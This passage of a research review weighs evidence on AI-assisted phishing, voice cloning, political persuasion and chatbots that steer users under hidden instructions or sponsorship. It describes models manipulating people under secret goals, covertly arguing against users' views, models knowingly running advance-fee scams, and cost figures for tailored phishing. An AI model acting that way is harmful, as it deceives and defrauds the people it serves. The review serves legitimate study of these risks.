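Czybik and colleagues write that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. They could tailor emails only to the 4,010 employees they found information about online. Most of the generic emails went to the other employees, who may differ in other ways, for instance by rarely using their university address. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had public information. In this group, the click rate was roughly 7% for the AI-written version and 5% for the human-written one. Compared with those rates,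 tailoring increased clicks by between 50% and 100%.

Even so, AI is more economical when there are many targets. Each AI-tailored email cost about three cents, so at a 10% click rate each click cost about 30 cents. The security researcher took seven minutes to write each email and about a quarter of them worked, so each click took nearly half an hour of skilled labour. A gang with one good writer and only a few targets would do better to use the writer. With 4,000 targets, the AI would get about 400 clicks for $120, while the writer would need almost 12 weeks of full-time work to contact them all.

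Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Their calculation depends on the share of clicks that earn the attacker money, which their trial did not measure.

AI seems to add little when it only writes the message. The two generic emails in the German trial did about equally well, and *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports that AI-written emails worked about as well as human-written ones in a trial with about 9,000 employees of a large public university. That trial imitated phishing from inside an organisation, where a message seems to come from a colleague's account. The advantage in the later trials came from automating the research on each target, which used to be too slow to do for thousands of people.

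However, more information about a target doesn't always make a scam email more effective. In the German trial, about 12% of people with little or a moderate amount of public information about them clicked on the tailored emails, compared with about 6% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used fewer specific facts when they had more material. People with large public profiles may also be more wary of emails from strangers.

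In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate simulated phishing emails that used one of four levels of personal information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they'd open the link, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Details that fitted the person's routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made it look fake. The participants knew that every email was fake and only stated what they would do, so the study is better evidence about what makes an email plausible than about how many people would fall for it.

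Heiding and Lermen sent a total of 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. The study didn't include human-written emails or younger people for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI made the emails more effective or that age made the volunteers more vulnerable. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

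### Cloned voices and faces

A scammer who can copy a voice can pose as the victim's grandchild or boss. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "the same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices, so they weren't simply giving it every time.

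The remaining listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips were easier to judge, so people may find it easier to detect a clone on a phone call that lasts several minutes.

In a later study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. British listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. In a second experiment the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners did much better with generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone, and judged only about 40% of those to be human. Convincing clones also seem to make people doubt real voices. Listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when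 they heard them among generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when they heard them among clones.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether 22 participants could tell human from AI voices reading the opening lines of scam calls, such as a warning about a bank account. Participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The AI voices were generic, so this seems to conflict with what Lavan and colleagues found. But the study used only two human readers and two AI voices, and the scripts gave both the same "ums" and pauses. One stilted human reader could have lowered the score considerably.

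These studies are good evidence that people shouldn't rely on their ears to detect a cloned voice, but weaker evidence about fraud. The listeners didn't know the people whose voices were cloned. A mother might notice that a caller with her son's voice doesn't talk like him, or she might be too frightened to notice anything. A clone also helps only when the scam depends on impersonating a particular person. Someone who claims to be calling from the bank can use their own voice, because the victim doesn't know what the bank's staff sound like.

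In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and Castro (2024) tested an AI system that held whole vishing (phone phishing) conversations. The system called 240 participants and tried to get sensitive information from them. Many disclosed it, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. An AI caller can therefore get people to do something risky, but showing whether AI makes scams succeed more often requires comparing its success rate with a human caller's.

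In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The case shows that the method can work, but not how often, since companies have little reason to publicise the calls that failed. Fraudsters also impersonate executives and suppliers successfully by email alone.

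### From a click to a payment

A rise in clicks may not produce a proportional rise in payments. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 generic emails, 400 people click and 5% of those pay, which makes 20 victims. It then switches to tailored emails and gets 1,000 clicks. If the 600 extra people are more cautious and only 1% of them pay, the gang gains six victims, so clicks rise by 150% but payments by only 30%. Payments could also rise more than clicks, because a well-tailored email might leave people more trusting at every later step.

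Payments can also fail for reasons unrelated to how convincing the scammer was. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Californian trial told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. A trial that counts clicks would record both attempts as successes for the scammer.

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the way from first contact to payment.

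| Step | What researchers have measured | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking | Real clicks on harmless links | Several times as many as generic spam; as many as a human expert in a small trial, fewer in a large one |
| Trusting | Ratings by 22 people after a week of texting | More trust than in briefly trained human partners |
| Complying | Installing an app; disclosing information by phone | More installations in the small trial; no figure for calls by people |
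| Paying | Payments by simulated buyers | Unknown for human victims |

The simulated buyers in the last row come from *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026). Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten commercial models play the seller in a common online scam, in which a stranger offers an item for free and asks for the delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents for each payment obtained.

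But the buyers were AI too, so the 61% isn't an estimate of how many people would pay. The same model played both parties, with the buyer given one of four personalities, from credulous to guarded. Only the guarded buyers, who wanted to know who they were dealing with, resisted much. The 61% therefore depends heavily on which personalities Squire chose, and a test with more guarded buyers would have produced a lower figure.

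The experiment is more informative about the sellers. Eight of the ten models went along with the scam in almost every conversation. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised the scam and took the money anyway. Other sellers stayed in the role but protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. Scammers can apparently automate short conversations like these very cheaply.

A marketplace scam may take only a few messages, while romance-baiting takes weeks of daily conversation, and a model has to process a growing history to keep its story consistent. Gangs will therefore probably automate short scams completely first, even if romance-baiting continues for some time to depend on the trafficked workers the insiders mentioned.

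### What evidence on payments would settle the question

The best evidence would come from the gangs' own records. Many gangs probably track who contacted whom and how much each victim paid, because workers in the compounds have quotas and their teams label targets and decide whether to keep pursuing them. When police seize such records, researchers could compare how a team's results changed after it started using AI with how results changed over the same period in teams that had not yet started. This would help separate the effect of AI from other causes of changes in takings, such as a rise in the price of cryptocurrency or a new bank rule.

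Researchers would need to measure at least payments per person contacted and payments per scam worker. If AI makes scammers more persuasive, payments per person contacted should rise. If it mainly lets each worker handle more victims or write in more languages, payments per worker should rise while payments per person contacted stay the same or fall. National totals for fraud losses combine these effects and include scams that didn't involve AI.

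Measuring whether AI makes scams succeed more often would require a large sample. If 0.5% of conversations end in payment without AI and 0.75% do with it, an increase of half, researchers would need about 15,600 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than a laboratory trial could collect, but a single scam compound might produce that many in a few months.

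AI companies also have useful data. OpenAI reports that it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, according to Heiding and Lermen, and it knows when it cut off each one. If investigators could link a scam network to its cryptocurrency accounts, they could check whether deposits fell after the cutoff, compared with similar networks that kept their access. A clear and lasting fall would be strong evidence that AI had been bringing in money. Steady deposits would be harder to interpret, because the network might have quickly switched to another company's model.

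With victims' consent, researchers could use bank records to match the messages each victim received to the payments they made or tried to make, including those the bank stopped. Researchers would also need conversations from people who were approached in the same way but didn't pay, and these people rarely report it. Without those conversations, researchers could describe how AI-assisted scams work on their victims but couldn't measure how often the scams succeed.

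## Whether talking to AI changes minds and whether tailoring helps

There is much better evidence on persuasion than on fraud because persuasion is easier to test. Researchers can have a chatbot argue with volunteers about government policy and directly measure how their opinions change. In experiments, talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes usually changes people's opinions more than a political advertisement does, and giving the chatbot information about the person adds little. The effect was much smaller in the one long test in ordinary use, partly because people rarely talk to chatbots about politics.

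### How researchers measure a change of mind

Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group talks to a chatbot about something neutral, because people often give a slightly different answer the second time anyway. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. Some researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the answers are, to compare surveys that use different scales. The better studies also ask again weeks or months later.

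An effect of 10 points is an average shift in ratings, so it doesn't mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides. If 100 people rate a policy, and a rating above 50 counts as support, an average shift of 10 points adds up to 1,000 points, which could be spread among them in very different ways.

| Who moves | People who change sides |
|---|---|
| All 100 people move by 10 points, and 15 of them started between 41 and 50 | 15 |
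| 25 opponents move from 30 to 70 | 25 |
| 50 supporters move from 70 to 90 | 0 |

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measures how many people changed sides after a single conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view and moved the average by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. To count the people on each side, the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot and counted neutral answers as votes against. By that count, the conversation brought 21 more people in every 100 to the chatbot's side. The figure is this high partly because a single step between "neutral" and mild support counts as a whole vote.

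### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

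The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and what the models were told about the user. The table shows how many points each change added to the effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, on open models with only basic chat training | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, on models that companies had already refined | 0.6 |
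| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

To make the chatbot more persuasive, the researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. A propagandist therefore doesn't need access to the best models or permission from the companies that make them.

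Of the eight sets of instructions, the one that called for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two campaign techniques, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the basic instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

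Many of the extra claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, however, only 62% were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

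The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the conversations persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Either way, people come away with the false claims.

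### Why two experiments disagree about tailoring

People who worry about AI persuasion often focus on tailoring, because a model can write a different argument for every voter. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that tailoring made GPT-4 much more persuasive. In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

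When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. So when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the human opponents, and human opponents did not clearly benefit from having it.

The 81% conflicts less with the gain of 0.4 points out of 100 than it seems to, because it comes from comparing GPT-4 with people. Compared with GPT-4 without the personal information, the odds were only about 49% higher, and the difference was barely statistically significant by the usual threshold. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and even the 81% figure is compatible with a true value from 26% to 161%. In the much larger British study, the range for the gain from tailoring was 0.2 to 0.6 points.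 Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overstate it.

Personal information may also have been unusually useful in these debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of arguments mattered more. They found no difference in style between the tailored and untailored debates and suspect that the information affected which issues GPT-4 raised. The choice matters less when a model can make 20 claims in a conversation, because one of them will probably suit the listener anyway.

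A second possible reason is that Salvi's participants argued whichever side they were randomly assigned, so their messages revealed little about what they really thought, and GPT-4 learned about them mainly from the profile. In the British study, people gave their own views, so even a model with no profile could read their objections and answer them. Nobody has tested either explanation directly, which would require an experiment that varied message length and personal information separately.

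Most other studies are closer to the British result. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes were, on average, no more persuasive than one well-written message for everybody. An exception is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, in which people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when they matched the person's ideology. People were also willing to give slightly more to politicians who used such messages, about $2 in every $100 for a typical difference in ideology. But people can like a message that fits their views without changing those views.

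### Conspiracy beliefs and candidates

Tailoring a message to someone's demographics relies on only a rough idea of why they hold a belief, and asking them is more informative. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed in conspiracy theories about their beliefs and had GPT-4 respond to each person's own theory. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was reportedly still there two months later. According to Jones and Bergen, Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's familiarity with obscure versions of these theories, which a human opponent would probably be unprepared to answer. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials with an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research.

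These trials show that the technique can make people less misled. But Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

People's preferences between well-known candidates are harder to change. In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The chatbot was more persuasive when it discussed policy than when it discussed personality,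 and it moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters.

Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opponents by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about 1 in 25 people in the United States and 1 in 10 in the other two countries changed how they intended to vote. Effects were above 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effects probably differed because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris but very little about psychedelics policy.

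The researchers told the chatbots to keep to the facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models learned. A campaign could therefore mislead voters even if it told its chatbot to be truthful.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

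Most early comparisons set AI against people recruited online, who have little skill in persuasion and little reason to try. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger opponents, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows each group's effect, in points out of 100, compared with a neutral conversation.

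| Persuader | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it did not clearly improve their results. Among people who opposed the assigned position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the human groups.

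The AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI's messages as short and slow as the debaters', its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. The software also held the human persuaders back, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. A canvasser can say 54 words in less than half a minute, so the AI's lead might be smaller in spoken conversation.

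Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people kept following an adviser through repeated errors unless someone told them the right answers.

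### From opinions to actions, and from persuasion to manipulation

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it seem to be different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies tested, instructing the chatbot to use facts changed attitudes most but produced the fewest extra signatures. The conversations mainly changed the attitudes of people who didn't yet support the petition, while most of the signatures they drew came from people who already did.

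They also found no correlation between how far each version of the chatbot moved attitudes and how many signatures it obtained. But with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The difference between strategies is firmer evidence because it appeared in both experiments.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the study with the debaters, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with an AI to get participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The average donation was about 7p higher with the canvassers than after a neutral conversation, and about 21p higher with the AI. Participants may be freer with a £1 windfall than with their own savings, so this result doesn't directly apply to fraud.

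None of these experiments separates honest persuasion from manipulation. Google DeepMind tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants faced choices with real consequences, including one that involved money.

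The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a model that does little harm in conversations about policy might do more in conversations about money. Using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so a company that only counts these techniques in a model's output could misjudge the model's influence.

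Success meant any change of belief or behaviour, whether the model had used a trick or a good argument. The control group read cards instead of having a conversation. Since conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message even when both come from the same model, part of the effect is probably due to the format. Comparing the two conversational conditions is a better way to isolate what manipulation adds.

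### How long the change lasts

Much of the effect disappears within weeks. The table shows the share that remained at follow-up. The first row comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had an undisclosed bias towards it.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 3 weeks | about 60% |
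| Hackenburg and colleagues, on British policy (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, on American candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI in the study with debaters | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. A change that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a campaign that persuaded someone in January would have lost most of the benefit by a November election, unless it kept talking to them.

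### When nobody has to listen

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation, whereas Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. They built a chatbot similar to the commercial ones, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Some of the people with an ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

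Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 moved by the single open conversation. When the question is treated as a ballot, covert persuasion moved about 1 person in 100, compared with 21 in 100 for the open conversation, and the true figure for covert persuasion could be zero.

The main obstacle was finding an opening to raise the subject. Although the researchers had picked one that touches on jobs and money, the chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the users had seen a mention. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of users still never saw a mention.

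The rarity of the covert arguments only partly explained their small effect. Among people who received the arguments because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. If claims are what persuade people, this brevity would limit the effect.

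Arguing harder would probably have made the chatbot's bias obvious. Even with these restrained instructions, users rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was also less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when those people perceived it as politically biased.

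The experiment could overstate or understate the risk. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a subject on which few people have fixed views, so covert persuasion may be even less effective in a heated election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the model to persuade, and an outsider could influence its sources, though that is a separate problem from how persuasive the model's own arguments are.

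People sometimes bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Those are shares of conversations, so the share of users who asked at least once over a whole campaign would be higher.

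A rough calculation shows how much these limits matter. If 5% of a million voters have a persuasive conversation, and every hundred conversations change 10 votes, the total is 5,000 votes. If the conversations took place months before the election and only 14% of the effect remained, the total would fall to 700. That could decide a very close race, but it is far fewer votes than the laboratory results alone would suggest.

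### Influence campaigns and election advertising

Propagandists also have to find an audience. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as cover, and its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents they passed off as leaks, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

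In both cases, the operators reached people through institutions that already had some credibility or an audience. The comments needed the least human help and did worst, which supports the sceptics' view that getting attention is harder than producing text. An official denial or a published article shows that a claim spread, but not that anyone believed it. OpenAI could also describe only the operations it had caught, and a more successful one might be better hidden.

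Campaigns in the United States used AI much more openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads for the November midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind about 90% of the ads. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026), some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

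The spending figure measures how much campaigns paid to show these advertisements, not how many votes they changed. An AI-generated crowd in the background is probably no more persuasive than a filmed one. A fabricated monologue is different because it can give voters a false belief about what a candidate said, but measuring that effect would require comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

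Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters by text message. The conversational experiments are more relevant to this practice than to advertising because a texting system, unlike an advertisement, can answer objections if the voter replies.

### The field experiment that would settle it

Those text messages would be a good way to measure how much of the persuasion seen in the laboratory also happens outside it. Researchers could take a random sample of voters from a campaign's contact list and have an AI system, openly identified as one, text each of them a question. The system would then discuss a ballot measure with one randomly chosen group of the people who replied and a neutral topic with the rest. A month later, a polling firm with no visible connection to the texts would ask both groups how they intended to vote.

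This design separately measures how many people are willing to talk and how far the conversation moves them. Suppose the conversation moves 10 people in 100 and a third of that effect lasts the month. To have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 3.3 percentage points, the researchers would need about 3,600 people in each group to answer the final poll. If 5% of voters replied to the text and half of those answered the poll, the researchers would have to text about 288,000 people. American campaigns send billions of texts in each election cycle, so this would be feasible.

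A simpler trial would compare everyone who received a text with everyone who didn't, but the researchers would need more than a million poll answers in each group. 95% of recipients would ignore the message, which would shrink the average effect to less than 0.2 percentage points.

Additional groups could talk to a human volunteer or receive a fixed message, to show whether AI adds anything to what campaigns already do. Tailoring would be harder to test. If using information from voter records changed the result by half a percentage point, detecting that change would take about 157,000 poll answers per group. A campaign would have the same trouble telling whether the personal data it bought was winning votes.

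Researchers couldn't ethically run the same trial with fake friends who hide their purpose for months. They would have to study operations that platforms discover instead. A platform has records of which users talked to the fake accounts and which similar users the accounts never contacted. If it surveyed both groups before telling anyone about the operation, it could estimate whether the conversations had changed users' views.

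## When a third party shapes what the user's own chatbot says

The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested rarely had a chance to argue its case. But someone who asks a chatbot which laptop or savings account to choose has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation. If a third party with a stake in the choice shapes the answer, it can influence the user through advice they asked for.

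### Four ways to influence an answer

A deployer gives its chatbot written instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally can't see. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as one telling a bank's chatbot to discuss only banking. But the bank could tell it to steer customers towards the accounts with the highest fees. The table compares this method with three others.

| Method | Who has an interest in the conversation | How the influence works |
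|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The deployer | The model follows instructions that the user can't see |
| Paid placement | An advertiser and the deployer it pays | The deployer shows the advertiser's product beside the answer or inside it |
| Planted web content | An outsider, such as a propagandist or a company | The chatbot finds the planted text in a search, or a developer trains a model on it |
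| Malicious chatbot | Whoever set up the chatbot | The chatbot draws personal details out of the user |

A deployer that secretly tells its chatbot to favour bad products is deceiving its customers. If the chatbot instead repeats a planted web page, the deployer may have been fooled along with its customers, though it may also have been careless about its sources.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

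Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested hidden instructions on 233 people. The participants considered imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that didn't exist or blaming oneself for the conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

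One assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of instructions plus a list of manipulative tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people changed their preference.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
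| Money: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problem: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problem: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for financial decisions with two of the assistants: 35.8% for the helpful one and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. By those figures, the hidden aim would have raised harmful changes by 26.5 percentage points instead of 33.1, which is still a large effect.

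Few participants mentioned any suspicion. Between 76% and 87% of those with a manipulative assistant described it as helpful. In the money scenarios, 13% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only a hidden aim, and 29% did when it also had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives directly, so other participants may have had doubts they didn't mention.

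The list of tactics didn't lead more people to harmful choices, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that more frequent manipulation was not consistently more successful. In the emotional conversations, 46% of the third assistant's replies tried to make the user feel good and only 5% used guilt, so a user watching for pressure or threats would have missed most of the manipulation.

The decisions were imaginary, so the participants lost nothing by choosing badly, and people may be more careful with their own money. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate.

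### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

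| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

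For the last column, the researchers calculated what share of the books each participant named as promoted really were promoted, then averaged those shares. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Placement alone made little difference, and the rate rose sharply only when the chatbot argued for particular books. The paper's headline comparison, that the rate with AI persuasion is nearly triple the rate with search placement, therefore depends partly on how poorly search placement worked. The 22.4% rate with search placement could easily be chance. The result held across five leading models from different companies, with no significant differences between them.

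People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often when the books were labelled and they had been warned in advance, though this difference could be due to chance. The true reduction could be about 12 points, but nearly half of people would still choose a sponsored book. This is a problem for any disclosure law that relies on labels alone.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its purpose, its advantage over random choice fell from 41 points to 21. But only 15% of those participants reported any bias, compared with 22% when the chatbot persuaded without hiding it. The main difficulty was noticing the bias, since people who did notice it could usually name the right books.

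Participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, so people valued the books they had been talked into about as much as others valued theirs. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

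Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the rest. A real sponsor might pay for promotion because people wouldn't choose its product on its merits. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect people's choices, but the harm depends on the products it promotes.

### Advertising in chatbots now

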